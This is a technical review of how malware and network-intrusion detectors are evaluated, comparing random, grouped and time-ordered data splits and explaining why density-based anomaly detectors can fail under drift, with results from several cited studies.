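Some of the later decline may come from F1's sensitivity to class balance. LAMDA was meant to have equal numbers of benign and malicious apps, but malware was scarce in 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which lowers precision and therefore F1. The collapse in 2017 was real, since the share of missed malware also rose. The later figures are harder to interpret. On McNdroid, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.40 to 0.36 between the two later periods, while its ROC-AUC rose from 82% to 84%.

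Kamol and colleagues also ran apps in a sandbox and mapped their function calls, and they report that combining these sources helps in the long run. LightGBM scored 0.48 for 2018–2025 with combined features and 0.36 with the file-based features alone. But the 0.48 comes from the combination method that did best in that test period, and someone deploying the detector in 2013 couldn't have known which method that would be. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns against using test data to select models or set alarm thresholds, because this fits the detector to the test period. The real benefit of combining the features is probably smaller than this 0.12 difference.

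### When the split changes which detector looks best

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, found that a random split inflates some scores more than others. People therefore can't rely on it to choose between detectors. The researchers tested six supervised classifiers, with unchanged settings, on two widely used collections of computer logs. The labels mark system failures and alerts, not attacks, but the classifiers work the same way as intrusion classifiers.

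One collection, BGL, comes from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer. Xiao and colleagues cut it into 47,479 windows of 100 lines, and about 10% of the windows contain an alert. For the time-ordered split, they trained on the first 70% of windows and tested on the rest. They measured average precision, which is precision averaged over all detection rates. Random guessing would score about 0.10.

| What the classifier receives | Model | Random split | Time-ordered split |
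|---|---|---|---|
| Count of each message type | Logistic regression | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Count of each message type | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.388 |
| Count of each message type | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Order of the messages | Neural network | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Wording of the messages | Logistic regression | 0.916 | 0.205 |
| Wording of the messages | XGBoost | 0.992 | 0.676 |

With the random split, 88% of test windows had exactly the same message counts as some training window, so a classifier could do well by memorizing the training windows. With the time-ordered split, 1,222 of the 2,746 message types first appear in the test period, and more than half of the anomalous test windows contain at least one of these new types. The classifiers that use counts or order treat every new type as the same "unknown" message. Those that use wording can still use the familiar words in a new message,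 which probably explains why one of them came first. But wording isn't enough by itself, since the logistic regression that used it came last.

To measure the effect of knowing the features in advance, Xiao and colleagues also built the best classifier's representation of the wording from all messages, including those after the cutoff, but gave it no labels for the later ones. Its score rose from 0.676 to 0.796.

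The other collection, HDFS, records the operation of a distributed file system. Its 575,061 sessions contain only 589 different patterns of message counts, and 99.95% of test sessions in a random split matched a training session. The sessions have no reliable time order, so Xiao and colleagues used a grouped split that keeps all sessions with the same pattern on the same side. Average precision was 0.98 to 1.00 under the random split and 0.62 to 0.87 under the grouped split. Logistic regression on message counts rose from fifth of the six to first. But the scores varied a lot with the patterns in the test set, so that ranking is uncertain too.

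Differences in test design may explain some long-running disagreements about which classifiers perform best. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, notes that careful comparisons of intrusion detectors contradict one another. In one, random forests beat neural networks, with 99.9% accuracy against 98%, while in others various kinds of neural network came first. Le argues that the tests differ in ways that can change a score by more than those margins.

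### Limits of time-ordered splits

A single cutoff gives only one sample of how a detector's performance changes over time. In their reassessment of TESSERACT, Chow and colleagues trained classifiers on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the following year. On one dataset, Drebin's AUT was 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. For MalScan, a classifier based on function calls, it was 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. A researcher who trained only on 2017 would have concluded that MalScan was slightly better, even though its AUT was 0.10 to 0.33 lower than Drebin's for the other three training years.

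Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several cutoffs, which gives 0.72 ± 0.06 for Drebin and 0.56 ± 0.16 for MalScan. Only seven of the 42 Android malware datasets they surveyed had been tested with more than one time-ordered split. The log study shows the same effect. XGBoost with message wording beat XGBoost with counts at three of four cutoffs, but at the earliest one it scored 0.84 and the version with counts scored 0.90.

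A classifier may also score low on later data because those data are harder, not because it is out of date. Retraining can help separate the two explanations. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month with correct labels for all the apps seen so far, and its AUT over the two test years rose from 0.58 to 0.82. Retraining thus recovered about three quarters of the drop from Drebin's cross-validated score of 0.91, and about 70% of the drop for MaMaDroid. Most of the loss therefore came from outdated training, although the retrained versions also had more training data. The rest could reflect harder apps or inflated cross-validated scores.

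Ordering apps by time requires correct dates, which are hard to get. Pendlebury and colleagues used a date stored in each app's code file. Attackers can change that date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Many researchers use the date on which VirusTotal first received an app, but Chow and colleagues found that this often differs from the app's publication date on Google Play. They recommend publication dates for modeling what an app store contains at a given time.

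Splitting by date also doesn't stop a classifier from learning other shortcuts. In the API Graph dataset, nearly all benign apps come from Google Play and most malware comes from VirusShare, a malware archive. Chow and colleagues tested the effect of such a mixture by taking benign apps from one market and malware from others. The Drebin classifier's F1 score fell from 0.90 to 0.08 when they swapped the sources in the test set, so it had mostly learned to recognize where an app came from. This may be one reason API Graph shows so little drift. Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM on its apps from 2012 and got an F1 score of 0.67 for 2014 and 0.68 for 2015–2018.

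Labels also change. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as benign if no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and LAMDA and McNdroid follow the same rule. Some apps that first look benign turn out to be malicious, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that the verdicts settle after about a year. They used no apps from after 2016, partly for this reason and partly because their archive had few verdicts for apps from 2017 and 2018. LAMDA appeared in 2025 and includes apps from that year, so its newest labels had no time to settle. Some of the "benign" apps in its last test years may be unrecognized malware, and a classifier that flagged them would be charged with false positives.

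All three datasets leave out apps that only one to three products flag, although such apps are common and probably the hardest to judge. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt API Graph with a threshold of two products instead of fifteen, the strongest classifier's AUT dropped from 0.84 to 0.77, and its AUT for the last 18 months dropped from 0.84 to 0.68. A strict threshold can therefore make drift look milder than it is.

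Data collected at a single time can't show drift, however one splits them, and even a few days can be too short. CIC-IDS2017, a popular dataset of network traffic, covers five days, with different attacks on different days. Splitting it between two of those days is a useful test of how a detector handles unfamiliar types of attack, but it can't show how benign traffic changes over months or years. Even a cutoff in the right place can leak information about the test data into training if an input's time window spans the cutoff, or if the features are scaled using the whole dataset, as *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* warns.

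### Which question each split answers

A random split measures how well a classifier separates benign from malicious items when new data resemble the training data. A classifier that fails this test has problems other than drift. Pendlebury and colleagues still use cross-validation to estimate accuracy without drift, but only if benign and malicious items come from the same periods and the share of attacks is realistic. Items that are near-duplicates of each other also need to be on the same side of the split.

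A grouped split, like the one for HDFS, measures how well a classifier handles patterns or families it hasn't seen. It can be used on data without dates, but it doesn't measure how often new patterns appear in practice. If they are rare, the grouped score will underestimate how well the classifier performs in use.

A time-ordered split measures how well a classifier trained on a certain date would have performed afterwards without an update. Old malware that keeps circulating after the cutoff belongs in this test, even if it closely resembles a training item.

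The right test length depends on how long the classifier will run before somebody retrains it. In the original TESSERACT experiment, Drebin did better than the neural network for the first few months and worse over two years. A team that retrains every quarter would have been better off with Drebin, even though the neural network had the higher AUT.

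## How density-based detectors work and why they are expected to withstand drift

Density-based detectors are unsupervised and flag inputs that lie where normal data are rare. Researchers hope these detectors will withstand drift because they have not learned from old attacks, but each still relies on an assumption about where attacks lie.

### From a density to an alarm

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an input x where the density of normal data is no higher than some threshold τ:

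$$p_{\text{normal}}(x) \le \tau$$

A density is probability per unit of volume, so it is high where normal inputs cluster. Nobody knows the true density of benign apps or network traffic, so a detector has to estimate it from a sample.

The simplest estimate is a normal distribution with the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of the training data. A new input's score is then its squared Mahalanobis distance, (x−m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−m), which measures how far it lies from the mean relative to the spread of the data in that direction. This works if the benign data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. A kernel density estimate can fit other shapes, because it places a small bump K on each of the n training inputs and averages them:

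$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x - x_i)$$

The drawback is that the sample needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features. Normalizing flows are meant to avoid this problem. They are neural networks that learn a reversible transformation of the data into a standard normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate a density for any input.

Setting the threshold doesn't require attack data either. An operator who accepts a false positive rate of 1% scores a set of benign inputs and sets the threshold so that it flags 1% of them. Benign inputs held out from training are best for this, because a detector usually overfits its training data. The threshold will be wrong if the supposedly benign data contain attacks. If 2% of the data are attacks, and the detector scores them all as more unusual than any benign input, a threshold that flags 1% of the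 data will still miss half of the attacks.

### Scores that avoid estimating the whole density

To raise alarms, a detector needs only the contour where the density equals τ, so estimating the density everywhere is more work than necessary. Many popular detectors instead use a simpler score that should be high where the density is low, and the operator can set a threshold on this score as described above.

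The *local outlier factor* compares the spacing around an input with the spacing around its neighbours. The detector finds the input's k nearest training inputs (often about 20) and takes the inverse of the average distance to them as the local density. It does the same for each neighbour, then divides the neighbours' average local density by the input's own. The full method sets a minimum for very short distances, which makes the score more stable. A score near 1 is normal, and a score of 3 means the neighbours' average density is three times the input's. Because the comparison is local, a deviation that would be trivial in varied web browsing can stand out in repetitive backup traffic.

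An *isolation forest* measures how easily random cuts separate an input from the rest. To build each tree, the algorithm takes a small random sample of the training data, typically 256 inputs. It picks a feature at random, cuts the sample at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and repeats this within each part until the inputs are separated or the tree reaches a depth limit. An input far from the others usually needs few cuts. If E[h(x)] is the average number of cuts for x over all trees, the score is

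$$2^{-E[h(x)]/c}$$

where c is the number expected for a typical input, about 10.2 for samples of 256. An input that takes 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes four scores 0.76. Inputs beyond the range of the training data all fall into the outermost regions, so an input twice as far out need not get a higher score.

A *one-class support vector machine* draws a boundary around the training data. With the usual settings, this is equivalent to transforming the training inputs and enclosing them in the smallest possible ball, which can have a complicated shape in the original features. A parameter ν limits the share of training inputs outside the boundary, so the operator effectively chooses the threshold before training. The score is the distance from the boundary, with a sign that shows which side the input is on.

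*Deep SVDD* replaces that fixed transformation with a neural network φ. The network is trained to map benign inputs close to a fixed point c, and an input's score is its squared distance from that point, ‖φ(x) − c‖². The network could meet this objective by mapping every input to c, so *Deep SVDD* has to restrict the network's structure. Even then, the network can map some attacks to the same place as benign inputs.

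An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an input into a shorter code and tries to reconstruct the input from it. It is trained to minimize the reconstruction error on benign data, and the same error serves as the score. Unfamiliar inputs are expected to have high error, but an input can have low error even if similar inputs are rare in the benign data. Suppose the number of bytes sent in benign traffic is always about 500 times the number of packets. An autoencoder can learn that relation and may reconstruct a connection with a thousand times the usual traffic almost perfectly, because the ratio still holds.

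*Masked prediction* scores an input by how well its parts predict one another. In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) applied it to records of network connections with 14 features, such as the service, the duration and the number of bytes sent. They trained a small version of the language model BERT to predict hidden features from the visible ones. To score a new record, they hid a random 15% of its features (about two) and took one minus the probability the model gave each correct value. They averaged the results over ten random choices of hidden features. Rare values and unusual combinations of common values both raise the score.

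Dragoi and colleagues point out that drift could make new data look more normal than they are when a model has a fixed vocabulary. Such a model treats every value absent from training as the same "unknown" symbol. As unknown values become more frequent, that symbol may become easier to guess than the real values would have been.

### The likelihood-ratio argument

Suppose someone knew both p_attack(x), the density of attacks, and p_normal(x). A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that the best rule for any given false positive rate is to flag x when

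$$\frac{p_{\text{attack}}(x)}{p_{\text{normal}}(x)} > t$$

for a suitable constant t. No other rule with the same false positive rate catches more attacks. A supervised classifier estimates this ratio, directly or indirectly, from labelled examples of both classes. A density-based detector estimates only the denominator. Flagging inputs with low p_normal(x) gives the same result as using the ratio with a constant numerator, so it amounts to assuming that attacks are equally likely everywhere.

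Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, made this assumption explicit. They choose a reference distribution μ and let h(x) be the density of the observed data relative to μ, which shows how many times more common an input is in the data than under the reference. An input is anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ. They then show that this rule solves an ordinary classification problem. Label the observed data "normal", draw artificial points from μ and label them "anomalous", and give the two groups weights in the ratio 1 to ρ. In this combined dataset, the probability that a point at x is normal is

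$$\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\rho}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ, which justifies the older trick of scattering artificial anomalies over the input space and training an ordinary classifier to separate them from the real data.

As Steinwart and colleagues emphasize, μ and ρ together form a model of the anomalies, even if nobody chose μ deliberately. Kernel and nearest-neighbour density estimates implicitly take μ to be uniform. If μ were instead fitted to last year's attacks, the rule would compare benign data with those attacks, as a supervised classifier does. Density-based detectors and supervised classifiers therefore differ in their reference distribution. Drift can make a distribution fitted to last year's attacks badly wrong, but new attacks cannot make a uniform distribution outdated, because it never described attacks accurately in the first place.

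The uniform reference is also a cautious choice in one sense. Among all rules with a given false positive rate, thresholding the density flags the largest volume of the input space, so it catches the most attacks if they are equally likely to appear anywhere. But attackers have a strong incentive to keep their attacks close to normal data, where this detector doesn't flag them.

Ignoring what is known about attacks also lowers the detection rate before any drift occurs. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with benign inputs at N(0,1) and attacks at N(4,1), the supervised classifier catches 98% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2.3%, and a density-based detector with the same false positive rate catches 96%. The gap grows if we add features that follow N(0,1) for both classes and so carry no information. With nine such features, a classifier that has learned to ignore them still catches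 98%, but the density-based detector catches only about 69%. With 99, the detector catches 19%, because ordinary variation in the useless features hides the unusual value in the useful one.

Security data often have hundreds or thousands of features. A density-based detector for such data depends heavily on someone choosing features in which attacks stand out, usually based on knowledge of past attacks.

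### The one-dimensional example without labels

The density of N(0,1) falls as x moves away from zero in either direction, so a density-based detector flags x when |x| exceeds a threshold. Here the threshold is 2, where the density is 0.054. The table compares this detector with the supervised classifier, which flags x > 2, when neither is updated.

| Change after training | Classifier: attacks missed | Classifier: benign flagged | Density rule: attacks missed | Density rule: benign flagged |
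|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Attacks move to N(2,1) | 50% | 2.3% | 50% | 4.6% |
| A new attack type appears at N(−4,1) | Almost all of the new type | 2.3% | 2.3% of the new type | 4.6% |
| Benign data move to N(1.5,1) | 2.3% | 31% | 2.3% | 31% |
| Benign data move to N(−2,1) | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% |

The density-based detector catches 98% of the attacks of the new type at −4, while the classifier misses almost all of them. But when benign data move to −2, the density-based detector raises false alarms on half of them, and the classifier raises almost none.

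Attacks that move to 2 defeat both detectors equally because they are closer to the benign data. A detector that looks for unusual inputs has no advantage when attacks become less unusual. Malware developers can produce this kind of drift against either detector if they can test their code against it and rework the code until the detector stops flagging it.

Drift in the benign data can reverse the density-based detector's ranking. Suppose benign data move to N(−4,1) and attacks to N(2,1). The benign inputs are now further from the old centre than the attacks, and the detector scores a random attack above a random benign input only 8% of the time. The supervised classifier's ranking would remain almost perfect. A density-based detector's ROC-AUC can therefore fall far below 50% on later data, and changing the threshold would not fix it.

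### The encoding of the features changes what counts as unusual

A density depends on the scale on which the data are recorded. Suppose the durations of benign connections follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute. The density is 0.99 per minute at 0.6 seconds and only 0.007 at five minutes, so the long connection is far more unusual by this measure. If we record the logarithm of the duration instead, as is common, the density becomes 0.010 for the short connection and 0.034 for the long one. The short connection is now the more unusual one, even though taking the logarithm loses no information.

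*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even when a detector estimates the density perfectly, which inputs it flags can depend on how the data is encoded. If a reversible function f re-encodes the data, the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by the factor by which f stretches the space around x. For example, replacing every duration with its percentile stretches the crowded regions and squeezes the empty ones until the density is the same everywhere, so a density threshold can no longer separate unusual durations from common ones. The paper also proves that for almost any ranking of inputs, some reversible encoding makes the true density follow that ranking.

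The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because re-encoding divides p_attack(x) and p_normal(x) by the same factor. A decision-tree classifier, for instance, hardly changes if someone takes the logarithm of a feature, since its splits depend on the order of the values. Re-encoding does affect a density-based detector, because the detector treats p_attack(x) as constant in whatever encoding is used. Attacks that are uniform over minutes are not uniform over log-minutes, so each encoding implies a different assumption about attacks. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating that assumption explicitly, for example by choosing a background distribution and using a ratio.

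Ordinary preprocessing can make a detector much less accurate. Dragoi and colleagues trained detectors on benign network traffic from 2006 to 2010 and tested them on later years. For most of their tests, they converted three numerical features (duration, bytes sent and bytes received) into categories, each about 10% wider than the one before. They also ran some detectors on the original numbers. The table gives ROC-AUC for 2011 to 2013.

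| Detector | With categories | With original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 75.3% | 95.1% |
| Autoencoder | 44.1% | 86.8% |
| One-class support vector machine | 71.4% | 71.2% |

The categories discard some detail, so this changes more than the encoding. Still, the autoencoder was either worse than guessing or fairly good, depending on how three of the 14 features were treated. Readers could easily mistake this effect for a difference in how well the methods withstand drift.

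### Deep density models can rate foreign data as likely

Some of the most powerful density models have assigned higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like those they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. The model assigned higher density to the house numbers. The average gap in log density was 1.07 bits for each of an image's 3,072 pixel values, or about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a factor of about 2^3,300. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher density to the house numbers. A model trained on the house numbers did not assign higher density to the animals and vehicles.

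Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an explanation that uses entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution is. Let P be the training distribution, Q the foreign one and p̂ the model. Then

$$E_P[\log \hat p] - E_Q[\log \hat p] = D(Q\,\|\,\hat p) - D(P\,\|\,\hat p) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

Here D measures how badly the model fits a distribution and H is entropy. A good model fits P well, so D(P‖p̂) is close to zero. Its poor fit to Q should then make the left side positive, which a detector needs. But if the foreign data are much less varied than the training data, H(Q) − H(P) is negative and can outweigh the poor fit. House-number images are smoother and simpler than photographs of animals. When Kim and Yoon added a little random noise to the house-number images, which raised their entropy, the flow's ROC-AUC for detecting them rose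 from very low to almost 100%.

A density-based detector can miss an attack even if its model of benign data is perfect. Suppose benign data have 100 independent features, each following N(0,1). The squared distance from the centre is then about 100 for a typical benign input and almost never below 60. An attack whose features have mean 0 but a standard deviation of only 0.5 has a squared distance of about 25. The density there is higher than at practically any benign input, so the detector never flags the attack, although it is easy to recognize because its features vary too little. Hardly any benign inputs lie in this region because its volume is tiny. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives a related explanation for images, in which regions of high density contain almost no probability. In network traffic, a flood of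 nearly identical requests might have this property.

Researchers have proposed many corrections. One flags inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density, which would catch the attack in this example. Others adjust for how far an image can be compressed, or divide the density by that of a second, more general model, which is again a likelihood ratio with a chosen reference. Researchers are still proposing new methods, such as the one in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

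More accurate density models have not solved this problem. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, a newer and more accurate type, and it still assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to images like those it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a case in which detection steadily improved as the density model was made less accurate.

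The encoding helped more. Ding and colleagues estimated the density of features from a pretrained image network instead of the density of pixels. The average ROC-AUC on four collections of foreign images was 93.2% with features from one network, DINOv2, and 63.8% with features from another, MAE. Measuring the distance to the nearest training images gave 93.1% with DINOv2 and 66.6% with MAE, so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of score.

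Most security detectors use tables of features, not images, and the failure seems much less common in tabular data. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) compared a normalizing flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average ROC-AUC, at 85.8%. The local outlier factor scored 81.7%, isolation forest 80.1%, Deep SVDD 76.9% and the one-class support vector machine 65.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with images to tabular data having fewer features, below 100 in most of the datasets, and weaker correlations between them.

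However, their definition of failure is relative. The flow fails only if a large enough share of the other detectors beat it and every one of those leads exceeds a set margin. On one dataset, the flow's ROC-AUC was below 50%, but this didn't count as a failure because only 7 of the 13 other detectors beat it, and the narrowest lead was 0.02 percentage points. The detector would still be useless to an operator. The tests also didn't involve drift, since the benign training and test data came from the same collection, and they covered far fewer features than the hundreds of thousands used by a detector like Drebin.

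### Unusual does not mean malicious

The best-known objection to anomaly detection in network security comes from Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors while operators used so few. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to what it has seen than at recognizing something new. They also argued that network traffic varies enormously even without an attack, so unusual events are common and mostly harmless.

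An alarm from such a detector means only that something is unusual, and an analyst then has to work out whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson called the gap between detecting something unusual and knowing whether it matters a "semantic gap". In terms of the likelihood ratio, their objection is that a low p_normal(x) is weak evidence of an attack if p_attack(x) is also low. For example, a new backup program may be the most unusual thing on the network, but few attacks look like a backup program. A better estimate of p_normal(x) would not help, because the missing information is about attacks.

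Sommer and Paxson did not advise abandoning machine learning. Stanford lecture slides that draw on their paper list several remedies, including narrowing the system's scope, processing alerts further before anyone sees them and giving analysts information that speeds up their work. Narrowing the scope can make unusual activity much more likely to be malicious. If a web form asks for a quantity and almost every visitor enters a number, a line of program code in that field is probably an attack. Another remedy on the slides is to use classification rather than outlier detection, but that brings back the dependence on old attacks.

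*Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* presents a method that starts from an unsupervised detector and adjusts it with a small number of labels. An algorithm chooses which inputs an analyst should label. The labels are needed because, according to the paper, purely unsupervised detectors often catch too few attacks. The usual way of combining labelled and unlabelled data starts from a supervised classifier instead, and in the paper's experiments it hardly detected new kinds of anomaly. On network intrusion data, the new method was more accurate than earlier ones and needed far fewer labels.

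The framework of Steinwart and colleagues may explain why a combination can work. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the reference distribution is half N(4,1), the known attacks, and half uniform between −10 and 10. At a false positive rate of 2.3%, the best rule flags inputs above about 2.13 or below about −2.51. It detects 97% of the known attacks, compared with 98% for the supervised classifier. It also detects 93% of the new type at −4, which the classifier misses almost entirely. The combined rule is still vulnerable to benign drift, and flags 31% of benign data if they move to N(−2,1).

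## Tests on attack types absent from training

Density-based detectors should have their clearest advantage on a type of attack that nobody has labelled. To test this, researchers remove one type of attack from the training data and measure how much of it each detector catches.

### An early tie

*Learning intrusion detection* (Laskov, Düssel and colleagues, 2005) made this comparison with KDD Cup 1999, a set of network connection records from two intrusion-detector evaluations by DARPA, the US defence research agency. About 80% of the records are attacks, so the researchers drew samples of 2,000 connections in which only 5% were attacks, with the attack types represented as evenly as possible. The training data and one test set came from the 1998 evaluation and contained the same attack types. The other test set came from the 1999 evaluation and contained 17 types absent from training, including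 a worm and a flood of emails.

The researchers tested seven supervised methods and four unsupervised ones, which score a connection by its distance from its neighbours or from the centre of a cluster. They averaged the results over 30 runs. On known attacks, the supervised methods clearly outperformed the unsupervised ones, and the best, a decision-tree method called C4.5, detected 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. On unknown attacks, all seven supervised methods did much worse, falling to about the level of the unsupervised methods, which performed about the same on both test sets. The support vector machine, which leaves the widest possible margin between the two classes, held up best.

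The unsupervised methods matched the supervised ones on unknown attacks but did worse on known ones. If that holds in general, supervised methods detect more attacks in any mixture that includes some known types. Laskov and colleagues still preferred unsupervised methods in practice where unknown attacks are likely, because these save the effort of labelling data. But they concluded that neither approach alone could solve the problem, and suggested combining labelled and unlabelled data.

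Even the tie may make the unsupervised methods look better than they are. The benign connections in the second test set also came from 1999, so changes in normal traffic may explain some of the supervised methods' losses. The unsupervised methods had no training step, which suggests they scored each connection against the rest of its own sample. If so, a change in normal traffic between the two years could not have hurt them, though it could hurt a detector trained on 1998 data and then frozen. The researchers also used labelled attacks to choose the settings of every method, including the unsupervised ones.

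### Adding labels to an unsupervised detector

Konrad Rieck, one of Laskov's co-authors, later worked on such a combination with three other researchers in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*. They start from a ball around the training data, like that of the one-class support vector machine. If φ is the transformation, c the ball's centre and R its radius, an input's score is

$$f(x) = \lVert\phi(x)-c\rVert^2 - R^2$$

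and the detector flags inputs with positive scores, which lie outside the ball. Training penalizes a large ball and unlabelled inputs that fall outside it. The new method adds a penalty for any labelled input on the wrong side, such as a known attack inside the ball. Known attacks can therefore move or shrink the ball, but the detector still flags anything far from normal data, whether or not it resembles them.

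The researchers first tested this on artificial data with two benign clusters. The training data had one cluster of attacks, and the test data had two more. A supervised support vector machine did worse than the unsupervised detector however many labels it received, and so did a method that adds unlabelled data to a supervised classifier. Even so, the unsupervised detector caught only about 40% of attacks. The new method beat all of them and came close to its best performance with labels for 15% of the training data. When the test data had no new clusters, however, the unsupervised detector was clearly worse than the supervised one. The experiment confirms that the problem can occur, but the researchers chose where to put the new clusters, so it doesn't measure how often real attacks appear in such places.

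The researchers also used real web traffic, recorded over ten days at a research institute, and 27 kinds of attack. No kind of attack appeared in both the training and test data. All the methods detected the ordinary attacks about equally well, with or without labels. The researchers then disguised the attacks by adding common web headers. The unsupervised detector's score, based on the part of the ROC curve with false positive rates up to 1%, fell to 70%. The new method separated the disguised attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly with labels for 15% of the training data, or 3% when an algorithm chose which connections to label.

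That is a large gain from about 30 labels, but the labelled attacks were disguised in the same way as the test attacks, so the detector could learn about the disguise in training even though the kinds of attack in the test were new. The web test also did not include an ordinary supervised classifier, so it is unclear whether one would have done as well. Few others had used labelled attacks in this way by the end of the decade. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) notes that most methods called semi-supervised add only labelled normal data.

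### Comparisons at different false positive rates

The broadest evidence for unsupervised detectors comes from Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), who tested 47 algorithms on 11 public datasets in *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, removing each category of attack from training in turn. Supervised classifiers did much better on known attacks, but their performance fell a lot on unknown ones. Unsupervised detectors found more of the unknown attacks but often raised many false alarms. Ensembles of many unsupervised detectors were the best compromise, since they did slightly worse than supervised classifiers on known attacks and better on unknown ones.

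*Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* (2020) similarly recommends supervised methods for known attacks and unsupervised ones for unknown attacks. It tested 17 unsupervised algorithms on 11 datasets. On 6 of the datasets, the best algorithm for that dataset scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. But an operator would need labelled attacks to find out which algorithm was best.

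False alarms make some of these comparisons hard to interpret. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, Xu and Liu (2025) withheld three attack types from training on CIC-IDS2017, the five-day collection of network traffic. A one-class support vector machine trained on benign traffic detected 65% of the withheld attacks, while a supervised neural network detected 17.5%. However, the one-class detector also flagged 6.7% of benign traffic, compared with 0.2% for the neural network.

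If 100 of 10,000 connections were attacks of these types, the one-class detector would catch 65 of them and raise about 660 false alarms. The neural network would catch 17 or 18 and raise about 25 false alarms. It would catch more with a lower threshold, but Xu and Liu don't report how many.

They also report that the local outlier factor detected 84% of the withheld attacks. This seems to be a mistake, because their own counts give 5,043 detections out of 13,261 attacks, or 38%. The 84% is the share of benign traffic that the detector correctly let through.

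### Held-out families at the same false positive rate

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, avoided this problem by setting every detector's threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of benign traffic. Zaro used a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, because the original contains labelling errors, and removed about 385,000 flows (each a record of one exchange between two computers), nearly all of them exact duplicates. The four supervised classifiers were a random forest, XGBoost, a 1D-CNN (a neural network that detects local patterns in the list of features) and an FT-Transformer (a transformer neural network for tabular data). All of them detected at least 99.9% of attacks from known families.

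Zaro then removed one attack family at a time from the training data. An isolation forest and an autoencoder served as comparisons. Both were trained only on benign flows, so every attack family was new to them. The table gives detection rates averaged over five runs. DoS attacks overload a server, and DDoS attacks do so from many computers at once.

| Held-out family | Test flows per run | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
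|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| DDoS | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Port scans | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
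| Mean | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 4.6% |

The supervised classifiers lost 24 to 77 percentage points, so the claim that they fail on new attacks is largely right. But the detectors trained only on benign traffic did worse on average. The isolation forest beat all the supervised classifiers on port scans, which account for nearly all of its 10.5% mean, but it averaged 0.4% on the other five families.

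How new a held-out attack family is to a classifier depends on which attacks remain in the training data. Every supervised classifier caught all the held-out DDoS attacks, probably because the training data still included similar DoS attacks. But the neural networks missed about 96% of DoS attacks after training on DDoS, so the resemblance didn't help equally in both directions. Averages across families therefore depend partly on how the attacks are grouped.

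The results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random samples and starting values. The random forest caught 81–85% of port scans in two runs and 23–26% in the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88% of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Zaro draws no conclusions about the botnet and web attack families individually, because they have so few test flows. Without these two families, the random forest's mean is still 76%, while XGBoost's rises to 53% and the isolation forest's to 15%.

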